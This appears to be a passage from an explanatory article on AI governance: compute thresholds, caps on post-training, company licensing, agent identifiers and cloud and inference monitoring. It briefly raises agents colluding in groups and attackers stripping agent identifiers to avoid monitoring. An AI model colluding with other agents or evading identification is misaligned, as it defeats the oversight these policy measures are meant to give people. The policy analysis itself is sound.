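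Rules for companies could require safety committees, internal reporting channels, registration or even a licence to operate. They might also require a company to review a model again before letting it reason for much longer, a change that training thresholds don't cover. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing can protect established companies from competition and that internal procedures can become a formality. Company rules do little to control open-weight models once anyone can download them.

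For AI agents, Goemans and colleagues suggest limits on what agents can access, unique identifiers, and standard ways for agents to communicate. These measures address problems that testing one model on its own can't reveal, such as several agents colluding. Researchers still need better tests of how groups of agents behave. An attacker who runs agents on private hardware can also leave out the identifiers.

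Cloud companies could check customers' identities, scan for dangerous content and watch for unusual computing patterns. Goemans and colleagues think these measures work best together. For example, a sudden rise in inference compute might justify inspecting a customer's records if an automated filter had also flagged dangerous content. But identity checks may conflict with privacy law, and monitoring customers who rent chips directly may require better technology for inspecting encrypted work. Harmful projects may also be too small to stand out, as the attack on the HAWK signature scheme would have been.

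Ansari is more optimistic about the technology for inference controls. Of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari rated them alone, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings assume a cooperative company and users of limited skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

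Goemans and colleagues accept that some of these ideas may be unworkable, but call on researchers to study their feasibility now instead of waiting until model-based rules have failed. They also recommend making society more resilient to misuse. For example, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening works the same way whether a customer used a licensed, downloaded or stolen model.

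### Could a treaty cap post-training separately?

The thresholds above trigger duties, but a cap would ban training beyond a certain amount. Ansari's earlier paper on hardware describes several proposals for international agreements on AI computing, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" with limits on operations, a licensing system and registers of chips. Some proposals for tiered rules would ban all training above a high threshold, with exceptions such as a multinational safety project.

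A cap on total training compute would still allow a developer to use most of that compute for post-training, and a separate cap on post-training would prevent this. Suppose a treaty allowed 10²⁵ FLOP in total, of which at most 10²⁴ could be post-training. A company could pretrain a model like K2 and add 10% more compute, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's o1. It couldn't add 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, even though the total of 9 × 10²⁴ would be under the overall cap.

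California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a separate rule for fine-tuning. A model already large enough to fall under the bill would have counted as a new model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning above that threshold would have been allowed but would have triggered new duties. The rule wouldn't have affected Composer 2.5, because its base model was too small and its added training was below the threshold.

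A separate cap on post-training would need a precise definition of it, but Olmo 3's midtraining and Cursor's continued pretraining already don't fit clearly into either stage. A tighter limit on post-training would give developers a reason to move more instructions and worked reasoning into earlier stages. A definition based on who does the training would avoid this problem for companies like Cursor, but not for a developer that trains its own model from start to finish.

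Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the cap, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers. Some proposals rely on chips that securely count their own operations. According to Ansari, developing these chips could take 18 months to four years, and deploying enough of them could take another four years. Even then, inspectors couldn't tell from the count alone which operations were post-training.

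### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold to decide which models need closer examination, and then testing those models' capabilities. Epoch AI likewise suggests that thresholds could be used to find models that deserve scrutiny, without predicting exactly what they can do.

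Some mistakes in a compute threshold are acceptable if regulators can correct them for individual models. The EU lets the provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that line. California's threshold is harder to defend on these grounds because the law has no similar way to add an individual model below 10²⁶ FLOP.

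How a threshold should change depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would remove the presumption of systemic risk from Composer 2.5. But the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. If the computation needed for a given performance has continued to halve every eight months, matching the performance of a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024, when the EU adopted its Act, would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2026.

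California's legislature chose to keep its law focused on the most advanced models, but acknowledged that less advanced ones might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Another option is to set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, but researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate it.

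All of these filters also depend on honest figures. Ansari's hardware paper found that the EU and the United States had relied on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical check. Billing records could provide such a check when a developer rents its chips, but not when it owns them.
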